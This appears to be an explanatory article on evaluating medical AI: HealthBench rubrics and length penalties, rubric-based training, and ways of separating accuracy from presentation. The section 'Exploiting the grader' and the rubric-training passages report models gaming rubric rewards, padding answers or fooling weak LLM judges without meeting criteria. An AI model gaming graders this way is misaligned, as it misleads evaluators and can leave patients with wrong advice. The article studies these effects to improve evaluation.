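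Simulated patients may be a poor substitute for real ones. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, simulated patients named a relevant condition far more often than real participants did. A language model playing a patient may also choose the correct answer because of medical information in its training, which would make the labels look more accurate than real patients' choices.

Real patients might judge accuracy reasonably well on average. In the German study that Richter and colleagues reviewed, patients favoured the answers that physicians also rated as more correct, but failed to recognise the potentially harmful ones. Training on such preferences could raise average accuracy without discouraging rare harmful answers, such as one that recommends twelve tablets a day.

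## Do medical benchmarks reward length, and what happens when models train on them?

As an alternative to votes from patients or clinicians, developers use rubrics to test and train medical models. Polished writing is less able to sway a rubric score than a vote, but a rubric can also reward length, because an answer that covers more topics usually meets more of the criteria.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

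HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a patient or health professional. The model under test writes the next reply in each one. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for every conversation, with positive points for things a good reply should do and negative points for faults. An LLM judge decides which criteria the reply meets, and the score is:

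score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones ÷ total positive points available

The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations that were difficult even for the best models. HealthBench Professional, from 2026, has 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant for clinicians. In about a third of them, the physicians were trying to provoke a bad answer.

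An invented rubric for the paracetamol question shows why longer answers can score higher. The table compares the three-line answer with two long ones. Both long answers cover every topic in the rubric, but one gives the correct daily limit and the other wrongly gives it as twelve tablets.

| Criterion | Points | Short, correct | Long, correct | Long, wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct daily limit | +10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
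| Gives the minimum gap between doses | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Warns about paracetamol in other medicines | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Says who should ask a pharmacist first | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains what to do after taking too much | +5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Advises seeing a dentist | +5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Compares paracetamol with ibuprofen | +5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends an unsafe dose | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Score | | 62.5% | 100% | 50% |

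The long answer that could injure someone's liver scores only 12.5 percentage points lower than the safe short one. If the rubric had three more five-point criteria that only the long answers met, the dangerous answer would score 64% and the short one 45%.

Padding alone earns no points here, because repeating the daily limit doesn't meet a second criterion. The rubric rewards coverage, and some of that coverage is useful, since somebody with toothache probably should see a dentist. But the formula doesn't deduct points for taking up the reader's time or for errors that the physicians didn't anticipate. For example, the long answer would lose no points if it misdescribed how paracetamol works.

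### Subtracting points for length

In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI acknowledges that developers could use long answers to raise HealthBench scores without making a model safer or more useful. The company therefore ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, estimated how much the score rose with length, and now subtracts that amount:

adjusted score = raw score − penalty × (length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

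An answer of 2,000 characters, or roughly 330 English words, keeps its raw score. Longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. The penalty is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, but only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, where recent models already score about 95 and can gain little by writing more.

GPT-5.1 had a raw score of 64.2, and its answers averaged 4,222 characters. The length adjustment subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters over the 2,000-character reference length, so GPT-5.1 loses 13.3 points and ends up at 50.9. GPT-5 had a slightly lower raw score, 63.1, but its answers averaged 2,904 characters. It loses only 5.4 points and ends up 6.8 points ahead of GPT-5.1, at 57.7.

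OpenAI's models then gave much shorter answers, down to about 2,300 characters with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) continues the series to September 2026, when the average answer was shorter than the reference length and received a bonus instead of a penalty.

| Model | Average length, HealthBench (characters) | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
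|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

Whether OpenAI's models have improved on the original HealthBench depends on the size of the length penalty. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the raw score fell by 6.2 points, but the adjusted score rose by 0.6. With a penalty below about 2.7 points per 500 characters, GPT-5 would still score higher. The reversal between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 depends much less on the penalty's size, because any penalty above about 0.4 points per 500 characters would produce it.

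On HealthBench Professional, the improvement doesn't depend on the adjustment. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5 by 17 points before the adjustment and 18.5 after, and its answers are shorter (3,185 characters against 3,616). OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is approaching the point where differences between the best models mostly reflect noise. It recommends the Professional version, which has better predicted results on the company's other tests.

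It isn't clear why the answers became shorter. OpenAI doesn't mention the length penalty in the test prompts, so the models aren't following an instruction to suit the scoring. The company might have selected for higher length-adjusted scores during development, or users might have preferred shorter replies. In the second case, user preferences would have made answers shorter, while the usual worry is that they make answers longer.

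### Everyday ChatGPT models and other companies

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for everyday chats in August. OpenAI tested them at their lowest reasoning setting, which is closest to how most people use them.

| Model | Average length (characters) | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
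| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,567 | 50.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,514 | 52.1 | 55.0 |

OpenAI describes Luna, the smaller of the two new models, as an improvement over GPT-5.5 Instant on every HealthBench evaluation. On the main version, Luna's raw score was 0.2 points lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's, and it came out ahead only because of the bonus for shorter answers. Its raw scores were higher on the Hard and Professional versions.

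Luna's answers also seem to have become more reliable, which its raw HealthBench score would not have shown. On a set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, its factual error rates were more than 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, as judged by an LLM with web access. OpenAI combines the three fields, so the medical improvement alone could be larger or smaller. Still, Luna's health answers became shorter while its errors on high-stakes questions fell.

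Adjusting for length can also change which company's model scores higher. The developers of KMed-31B, a medical model from November 2026, ran several rival models on HealthBench Professional with extended reasoning switched off. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol 67.9 to 62.4 on raw scores but lost 57.8 to 59.1 after adjustment. The size of the corrections implies that Claude's answers averaged about 5,500 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 3,100. These scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's own, because KMed-31B's developers used GPT-5-mini as the judge and OpenAI used GPT-5.4.

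Health results for other Claude models are harder to interpret. Anthropic included healthcare in its tests of Claude Opus 5 and describes the model as substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 overall, but that comparison doesn't show whether its medical answers were better or only longer. Vellum, an AI software company, lists adjusted HealthBench Professional scores of 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 56.6 for the newer Fable 5.1. The newer model's lower score could reflect worse answers or just longer ones.

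Differences of a few points can also come from the way researchers run the test. In 115 of the 525 conversations on HealthBench Professional, the user sends at least two messages, and some software passes only the last message to the model. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report in *MDIA* that giving their system the whole conversation raised its score by about 6 points, which is more than the gap between many of the models above.

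### Changing length on purpose

A better way to test whether a benchmark rewards length is to have the same model answer the same questions at different lengths. Zhao, Yang and colleagues did this in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), using Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language test they published in November. Physicians wrote its rubrics and linked every medical claim to a passage in a guideline or other reference. An answer containing any listed safety-critical error gets no points, so, unlike in HealthBench, extra coverage can't make up for a dangerous mistake.

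The researchers told two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, to answer 406 clinical cases concisely, normally or in detail. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 506 characters to 1,905, and Qwen's from 824 to 2,519. Scores rose by an average of 5.8 points, on a 100-point scale, for every 1,000 extra characters, even though dangerous errors received a zero.

OpenAI's penalty for HealthBench works out to almost the same rate, 6.0 points per 1,000 characters. This is a coincidence, because a Chinese character carries much more meaning than an English letter, so 1,000 Chinese characters make a far longer answer. As Zhao and colleagues note, asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, and some of the extra points may reflect useful information.

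Adjusting for length barely changed the rankings of ten models. On cases built from real laboratory reports, the order stayed the same. On simpler written cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 45.3 to 40.7 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, while Baichuan-M4 kept a lead of about 20 points. A benchmark that rewards length can therefore still rank most models in the same order as it would after adjusting for length, if their answers differ less in length than in content.

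Cruz and Rey-Blanco shortened their system's answers because HealthBench Professional penalises long ones. The system, built on Google's Gemini models, sends a question through several steps, including a literature search, a specialist reasoner and a final check. They told it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut filler and introductions, but never doses, warning signs or possible diagnoses. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score, with GPT-5.4 as judge, rose from 61.7 to 62.7.

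The shorter answers probably met fewer criteria. Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute the gain to a smaller length penalty, which implies that both scores include the penalty. In that case, cutting 1,594 characters would add 4.7 points even if the answers met the same criteria. The actual gain was 1.1 points, so the score before the penalty must have fallen by about 3.6, from 68.7 to 65.0. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the score also fell, from 67.7 to 65.9, although a footnote gives these two figures in the opposite order.

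A busy clinician might still prefer the shorter version, since the system removed more than a third of the text for a modest loss of rubric points. The changes in the published scores are also small compared with their uncertainty, as the standard error of a single score is about 2.3 points. But cutting further would probably have done harm. The system's answers under 2,000 characters averaged 47 points because they left out important details, while those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 71.

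### Rewarding each criterion separately

Training on a rubric rewards a model for earning every available point. KMed-31B's developers measured how strongly this affects the length of replies. They started with Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and generated conversations between simulated patients or clinicians and an assistant. An LLM wrote a rubric for each training conversation, and Gemma judged the model's replies. The developers used the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench only for testing.

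The developers compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the first, the judge marked each criterion separately and a formula added up the points. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the reply one overall rating. After 200 training steps, the models scored as follows.

| Reward | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
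| Each criterion separately | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 |
| One overall rating | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 |

Separate marking scored higher on both raw measures but much lower on both length-adjusted ones. Its final answers grew to about twice the length of the others. The length corrections imply averages of about 8,700 and 4,400 characters on HealthBench Hard, or roughly 1,400 and 700 words.

The developers suggest that an overall rating stops rising once an answer is good enough. Suppose a rubric has 20 equal criteria and an answer meets 15 of them. If each criterion is marked separately, adding a paragraph that meets one more raises the reward from 0.75 to 0.80, the same gain as for each earlier criterion. A judge giving one overall rating might award 9 out of 10 with or without that paragraph, so the model would gain nothing by adding it. By the end of training, answers met 89.6% of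 the positive criteria under separate marking and 72.9% under the overall rating.

The adjusted score of 3.8 exaggerates how bad the longer answers were. The same formula would give a blank reply on HealthBench Hard a bonus of nearly 16 points. OpenAI also estimated the penalty from its own models, and it may not stay linear for answers as long as these.

The extra text still added little to the raw scores. On HealthBench Hard, the model trained with separate marking wrote about 4,300 more characters than the other model and scored 5.7 points higher. That is about 0.7 points per 500 characters, compared with a typical gain of 3.9 for OpenAI's models. Training had pushed the model's answers well past the length at which adding text improved them efficiently.

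Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Scoring higher, answering worse*. In medical and dialogue tasks, replies stayed more appropriate when they were judged as a whole than when scores on separate criteria were added up.

### What improved after rubric training

KMed-31B's developers chose the overall rating. They followed it with a shorter stage in which the judge wrote new rubrics during training, then merged the result with models trained on medical questions that have a known answer. Without extended reasoning, the finished model had a raw score of 41.9 on HealthBench Hard, compared with Gemma's 23.0. After adjustment, the scores were 25.3 and 18.5, so about a third of the gain remained. On HealthBench Professional, nearly three quarters of the gain remained.

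Adjusting for length also changed how the model ranked against its competitors. KMed-31B's raw HealthBench Hard score of 41.9 was higher than those of GPT-5.6 Sol (38.6) and Claude Opus 5 (38.3). After the adjustment, KMed-31B had the lowest score of the three, at 25.3, compared with 41.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.0 for Claude Opus 5.

A breakdown of the raw scores shows what the training changed.

| Type of criterion on HealthBench Hard | Gemma | KMed-31B | Change |
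|---|---|---|---|
| Context awareness | 9.0 | 36.2 | +27.3 |
| Completeness | 21.4 | 45.8 | +24.4 |
| Accuracy | 34.9 | 44.0 | +9.1 |
| Instruction following | 55.4 | 58.8 | +3.4 |
| Communication quality | 73.0 | 69.8 | −3.2 |

Accuracy rose, though much less than completeness. The rise counts against the idea that a reward favouring thorough answers must make medical content worse. But a longer answer has more chances to state the correct facts that a rubric lists, so the accuracy score can rise even if the share of statements that are wrong does not fall. The developers did not report that share, which would have settled this.

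The small fall in communication quality is consistent with the growth in length, because a 4,100-character answer has to be better organised than a 2,600-character one to be equally clear.

The largest gains were in skills that ordinary preference training may discourage. The score doubled from 25.1 to 50.1 on conversations that test how a model handles uncertainty, more than doubled on those where the model needed to ask for missing information, and rose from 31.6 to 53.3 on emergency referrals. Reward models trained on people's choices tend to score hedged answers lower, whereas a rubric can give points for expressing doubt when it is appropriate. The developers also wrote their training examples to teach the model to look for missing facts and question mistaken assumptions, so the gains can't all be attributed to the rubrics.

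### Better conversations and worse exam results

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, found that training on rubrics can improve a model's conversations while making it worse at medical exams. Their training raised Qwen3-32B's score on HealthBench Hard, which grades answers against physicians' rubrics, from 9.5 to 33.2. The model's accuracy on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from licensing and specialty exams, fell from 22.4% to 17.6%.

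The two kinds of test measure different abilities. In tests by KMed-31B's developers, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest MedXpertQA score of any model, 71.3%, but scored only 23.1 on HealthBench Hard. The medical model Shanzhi-M1 scored only 19.3% on MedXpertQA but 44.7 on HealthBench Hard, according to its own developers. A high HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence that a model knows more medicine.

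Rubrics may not cause the exam losses, though. When KMed-31B's developers fine-tuned Gemma on example consultations, before using any rubric, accuracy fell by 5.6 points on MedXpertQA and by 3.2 points on a set of published clinical cases. Reinforcement learning that mixed rubric rewards with exam-style questions then recovered about half of each loss. In Fully Open Meditron, another medical project from 2026, adding synthetic clinical cases to the fine-tuning data improved open-ended answers but lowered exam accuracy by 1.3 points, again without rubric rewards.

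These losses seem to come more from moving a model towards conversation than from rewarding length. They are also avoidable. KMed-31B's developers trained a separate specialist model for each kind of task, then combined them. The finished model answered 56.3% of MedXpertQA questions correctly, compared with 53.9% for the original Gemma.

### Exploiting the grader

A model trained on rubric rewards can also learn to get high scores from the judge without meeting the rubric's criteria. *Reward hacking in rubric-based reinforcement learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied this in medicine and science. With a weak judge, models earned steadily higher rewards during training, but the gains did not carry over when more reliable judges graded the same answers. A stronger judge did not fully solve the problem. Even strong judges using a rubric sometimes preferred answers that judges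 without one rated lower.

The first failure is a judging error, so better judges should reduce it. In the paracetamol example, a judge might award the ten points because the answer states a safe daily maximum, without noticing that the figure is wrong. Such mistakes could be more common in long answers, since the automated error detector in *When Rubrics Fail* caught fewer errors in longer medical answers.

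The second failure comes from the rubric. A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still favour a worse answer, because no rubric lists everything that makes an answer good or bad. To write a complete one, physicians would have to foresee every unusual error, such as an odd false claim about the liver, and decide in advance how many extra warnings are too many. A model produces a huge number of answers in training, so some will probably score well because of what the rubric leaves out.

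Rubrics therefore change the incentive to write long answers more than they remove it. An answer can win votes by looking thorough, but to score on a rubric it has to contain something the rubric's author thought worth mentioning. This is an improvement, and it probably explains why accuracy rose along with length in KMed-31B. But when the reward adds up separate criteria, it favors longer answers until every criterion is met. A patient who only wants to know how many tablets to take then has to find the number in 1,400 words, and this doesn't lower the model's score unless a criterion covers ease of reading.

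## How should medical evaluations separate accuracy from presentation?

A vote or a rubric total combines an answer's correctness and its presentation into one number. Evaluators can try to separate the two by estimating how much of a score came from length or formatting and subtracting that part. This takes little work but can't distinguish padding from useful detail. Evaluators can get clearer results, with more work, by writing answers that differ in only one respect and comparing how people or LLM judges react to them.

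### Adjusting rankings for length and style

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known adjustment for length. AlpacaEval is a general test in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The original version was easy to game. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

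The researchers fitted a formula to the judge's choices:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model effect + length effect + question effect)))

The model effect is model A's overall advantage over model B. The length effect depends on how much longer A's answer is, and the question effect accounts for some questions suiting one model better. Setting the length effect to zero estimates how often A would win if both answers were equally long. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed versions. The correlation between the resulting model ranking and Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on people's votes, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

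In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang controlled for style by adding length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks chatbots from users' votes. Length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

The main objection is that the correction may remove credit for useful detail. Suppose raters choose assistant A over assistant B 65% of the time because A's answers include a warning about liver disease, which also makes them longer. If A tends to win only when it includes the warning, the formula may attribute the wins to length and put the corrected rate at 50%, although raters had a good medical reason for their choice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may correlate with quality. Arena gives a similar caution about its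 later correction for positive sentiment.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method also needs both long and short answers from every model. If one assistant always writes 300 words and another always writes 50, no one can tell from the votes whether the first wins because its answers are better or because they are longer.

A correction for length can raise the scores of bad answers. After Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, its raw win rate was 3.7%. The correction treated the losses as an effect of length and raised the rate to 25.9%. Adding a safeguard lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

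Even a perfect correction for length would only show which answers raters prefer at equal length. Raters who don't know the daily limit for paracetamol will not notice when an answer recommends an overdose, whatever its length.

### Subtracting a fixed amount

OpenAI's adjustment to HealthBench, which deducts points in proportion to length above 2,000 characters, doesn't require comparisons between models. But it deducts the same amount for every extra character, while extra text usually adds fewer and fewer points as answers get longer. In the KMed-31B experiment, the penalty took far more points from the longest answers than their extra text had added. Dubois and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the effect of length level off.

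A penalty estimated from one company's models may also be too high or too low for others. On the written cases in Med Evidence Bench, Zhao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 7.9 points per 1,000 extra characters and Qwen3.8-Max gained 4.2. They applied a common rate of 5.8 to all ten models, which is too high for Qwen and too low for DeepSeek. They describe the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis, which checks whether the conclusions depend on length, rather than as scores free of length's influence.

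The bonus for short answers may encourage omissions. Cutting a 300-character warning from an answer adds 1.8 points to its adjusted HealthBench score. If the warning meets a criterion in the rubric, removing it will usually lower the score overall. But if the physicians didn't think to include it in the rubric, removing it still raises the score by 1.8 points. Evaluators could avoid this by giving no bonus below the reference length. Either way, they should publish the raw score and the average length next to the adjusted score, so that readers can see how much the adjustment matters.

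### Changing one thing at a time

Evaluators can test the effect of presentation directly by comparing answers that state the same facts but differ in length, reading level or tone. To test the effect of accuracy, they can keep the style the same and plant an error in one answer. For example, they could write a short and a long answer about paracetamol that both give the limit as eight tablets, then change "eight" to "twelve" in a copy of each.

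*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to test reward models on general questions, mathematics, code and safety. Each question has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing every right answer with every wrong one gives nine results per question. Comparisons within the same style test whether the reward model can detect the error, while those in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style test whether style outweighs the error. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, a leading reward model of the time scored the right answer higher in only 46.6% of comparisons, slightly below chance.

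In one example, a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong version's score to 4.66. Newer reward models may have the opposite bias, since several score long answers lower. The nine comparisons would also detect that bias.

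It is difficult to change an answer's length without changing its facts. In RM-Bench, the concise correct answers to general questions averaged 40 tokens and the detailed ones 351, so the short versions must have lost some content. In a medical test, a clinician should check that both versions would lead a patient to do the same thing. Tone can be just as hard to change on its own. In an example from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the authoritative version of a false claim about charging phones cites a 2021 paper, so a reader might believe it because of the apparent evidence rather than the tone.

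Planted errors can also show whether an LLM judge can reliably grade medical answers. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 language models on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. Each model saw one note at a time and succeeded on a pair only if it flagged the faulty note and cleared the correct one. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs, and 13 of the 15 models did worse.

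Their scores on a standard measure, F1, had looked moderate. F1 combines the share of flagged notes that really are faulty (precision) with the share of faulty notes that the model flags (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If half the notes are faulty, a model that flags every note has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67 even though it gets no pair right. The models tested had at most 70 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the leading assistants would do. But F1 could overstate any judge's accuracy in the same way.

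Judges also need something to check an answer against. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 errors in records of AI agents working with patients' health data. The study also included 60 harmless edits to check that judges weren't just reacting to any change. Judges who saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct records and couldn't tell them from faulty ones. When they also saw the agent's actions and the patient data it had retrieved, they flagged 6% to 8% of correct records, and flagged faulty ones 59 to 83 percentage points more often, depending on the instructions and the type of error. A judge marking an answer about paracetamol should likewise be given the official dosing advice.

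Evaluators can plant many errors with little effort, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the mistakes assistants really make. Ghafouri's dosing errors were tenfold, whereas twelve tablets is only 50% over the limit. Evaluators can make the test more realistic by copying errors from real chatbot answers.

### Reporting different kinds of error

One accuracy figure can hide a dangerous mistake. Suppose the three-line paracetamol answer makes six claims and the 300-word one makes 30:

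| | Three-line answer | 300-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 0 of 6 | 1 of 30 |
| Claim-level error rate | 0% | 3.3% |
| Contains at least one error | No | Yes |
| Worst error | None | Could injure the liver |
| Important omission | What to do after taking too much | None |

The 300-word answer would look 97% accurate if an evaluation published only the claim-level rate, and better than the safe answer if it counted only omissions.

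Results from Med Evidence Bench show why errors and omissions need separate scores. On cases built from real laboratory reports, the ten models incurred on average 4.5% of the available penalties for dangerous errors, but they earned only 16% of the points for recommending the right next steps. A model that recommends little has few chances to recommend something dangerous, so a good safety score can partly reflect missing advice.

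Averages can also conceal differences between medical fields. In a study by Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians judged that 38.2% of pathology answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness, but almost none did in general surgery or endocrinology. Some of this difference may be because the pathology questions were harder. The researchers recommend publishing failure rates directly instead of relying on a preference ranking.

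Clinicians are the best judges of severity, but they are expensive. In *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation*, raters first decided whether each answer was safe. Five raters then scored the unsafe answers from 0 (no meaningful potential harm) to 3 (major harm), without knowing which chatbot had written them. Severe errors may be rare, so a small sample can miss them. If none of 60 answers contains a severe error, the true rate could still be about 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 answers without a severe error.

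LLM judges make larger samples affordable but are less reliable at detecting omissions. Ghafouri cites work by Fox and colleagues in which LLM judges detected added or altered content in AI-written clinical notes but detected omissions little better than chance. LLM judges are also poor at finding invented facts in summaries of clinical documents, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026). But they can do well when given specific criteria. The Med Evidence Bench judge agreed with the majority of three physicians about as closely as individual physicians agreed with their colleagues, although the researchers checked it on only one model's answers.

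*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) uses separate instructions for errors and omissions, which may help. But its prompt requires the judge to find even the smallest omission that could cause a very low level of harm. A judge that follows this literally will find fault with nearly every short answer. Evaluators should also test the judge on short answers that clinicians consider complete.

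*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) proposes that a judge's scores should vary by less than 5% when the same content appears in a different order or the judge uses a different scale. Evaluators could set a similar limit for changes in length that don't alter the content. But a judge that gave every answer the same score would pass, so the test is useful only if evaluators also check whether the judge catches planted errors.

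### Testing lay readers

Asking readers how many paracetamol tablets they would take over the next 24 hours, and whether they would check with anyone first, would be a better test than expert ratings or reading formulas, which can't show what a patient will do with an answer. Readers' replies would show whether they had understood the advice and whether they would follow it. Their ratings of the text wouldn't be enough, because in the simplification trials people's ratings were a poor guide to how well they understood what they had read.

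Some readers will already know the daily tablet limit. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes a way to account for this. The researchers recorded participants' answers to questions before and after a conversation with an advisor that may have been instructed to mislead them. They also asked whether participants had consulted other sources, and gave them the correct answers at the end. That last step is essential in a medical study, because participants could otherwise leave believing they can take twelve tablets a day.

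To find out whether length makes readers more trusting or more discerning, researchers need a two-by-two design with correct and wrong answers, each in a short and a long version. Each participant would see only one version of each answer. The invented acceptance rates below show three ways the long versions might differ from the short ones.

| Invented results | Short answers | Long: general rise | Long: better discrimination | Long: worse discrimination |
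|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept correct answers | 60% | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| Accept wrong answers | 40% | 55% | 30% | 60% |
| Difference | 20 points | 20 points | 40 points | 10 points |
| Average acceptance | 50% | 65% | 50% | 65% |
| d′ | 0.51 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.27 |

In the general rise, length makes people accept both correct and wrong answers 15 percentage points more often, but they are no better at telling them apart. With better discrimination, people accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. In that case, a study that measured only average trust would find no effect. It also couldn't distinguish the general rise from worse discrimination, because average acceptance is 65% in both.

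The last row is a measure from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to say yes:

d′ = z(acceptance of correct answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z is 0 for 50%, 0.13 for 55% and 0.67 for 75%. Using d′ helps when acceptance is close to 100%, because differences in percentage points are compressed there. If people accept 95% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones, the difference is only 10 points, but d′ is 0.61, higher than for the short answers in the table. Since the two measures can disagree, researchers should publish all four acceptance rates.

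Longer answers aren't always harmful when they make people accept more correct and more wrong answers. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and gives 1,000 answers. With the invented rates, people would accept 540 correct and 40 wrong short answers, compared with 675 correct and 55 wrong long ones. The long versions therefore lead people to accept 135 more correct answers and 15 more wrong ones. They do more harm than good only if following a wrong answer does, on average, more than nine times as much harm as following a correct one does good. That is plausible for questions about overdoses but not for advice on a mild cold.

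The number of participants determines much of the cost. If acceptance is near 50%, a study needs about 800 judgements for the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in average acceptance. It needs about 3,100 for the same chance of detecting a 10-point change in the difference between acceptance of correct and wrong answers. If each person judges eight answers, that is about 400 people, and somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to be similar. The study also needs many different medical questions, or one obvious error could decide the result.

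Such a study would still be somewhat artificial. If half the answers are wrong, participants may become more suspicious than they would be at home. Researchers could use fewer wrong answers, but they would then need more participants. People who only imagine a toothache may also read more patiently than people who have one.

### Testing a model before and after preference training

To find out whether preference training caused a problem, developers would have to run these tests on the same model before and after that training, with the same questions, instructions and search tools.

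Researchers could then shorten the trained model's answers to the original model's typical length, without changing the main medical advice, to test whether length explains any increase in the wrong advice readers accept. Length would be the likely cause if the increase disappeared, and an unlikely one if it remained. Researchers could also train a second copy of the model for just as long on comparisons that reward only accuracy, which would help separate the effect of the raters' preferences from the effect of extra training.

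A developer that has kept the version of its model from before preference training can test it with little additional computing. Outsiders have to use open models, and the results may not apply to commercial assistants. Modern training also mixes preferences with other rewards, so there may be no clean earlier version to test.

### Current practice

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's benchmark for health assistants, scores safety and style separately. It tested ten models, each in 1,200 conversations with simulated patients. Two LLM judges scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, including clinical safety and triage. A separate dimension, conversational quality, covers brevity, clarity and tone.

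Scoring conversational quality and triage separately can show when a model does well on one but poorly on the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on conversational quality in essentially every conversation but on triage in only 36%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest triage pass rate, at 88%.

Much of this doesn't show in the overall score. Clinical safety has the largest weight, 2.0 out of 8.3, and conversational quality has 0.9. But an assistant with the lowest possible score for safety and full marks for everything else would still get 4.04 out of 5, higher than six of the ten models tested. Vatanparvar and colleagues warn that the overall score is not a safety gate and that users should inspect each dimension. Style isn't fully separate either, since empathy counts towards clinical helpfulness.

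The judges were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which also ranked first and second. The researchers hid the models' names, but a judge may still favour answers that resemble its own. Clinicians checked 75 conversations, and the judges' scores were within one point of theirs in 79% to 93% of cases. This is reassuring, although one point can separate a pass from a fail. The patients were simulated, so the benchmark can't show whether real patients would understand the advice or reject a mistake.

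Two smaller studies of patient questions also didn't test whether patients understood the answers. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* scored answers to 61 questions separately for safety, accuracy, empathy and readability. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, on nerve pain in diabetes, added a score for how easy the advice is to act on.

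*InclusionMed* (2026), a broader index, started with 388 candidate benchmarks and ended up with five, including one of its own. None of the five mainly covers patients and the public. The index uses the length-adjusted score for HealthBench Professional and dropped the original HealthBench because models' scores on it were too similar.

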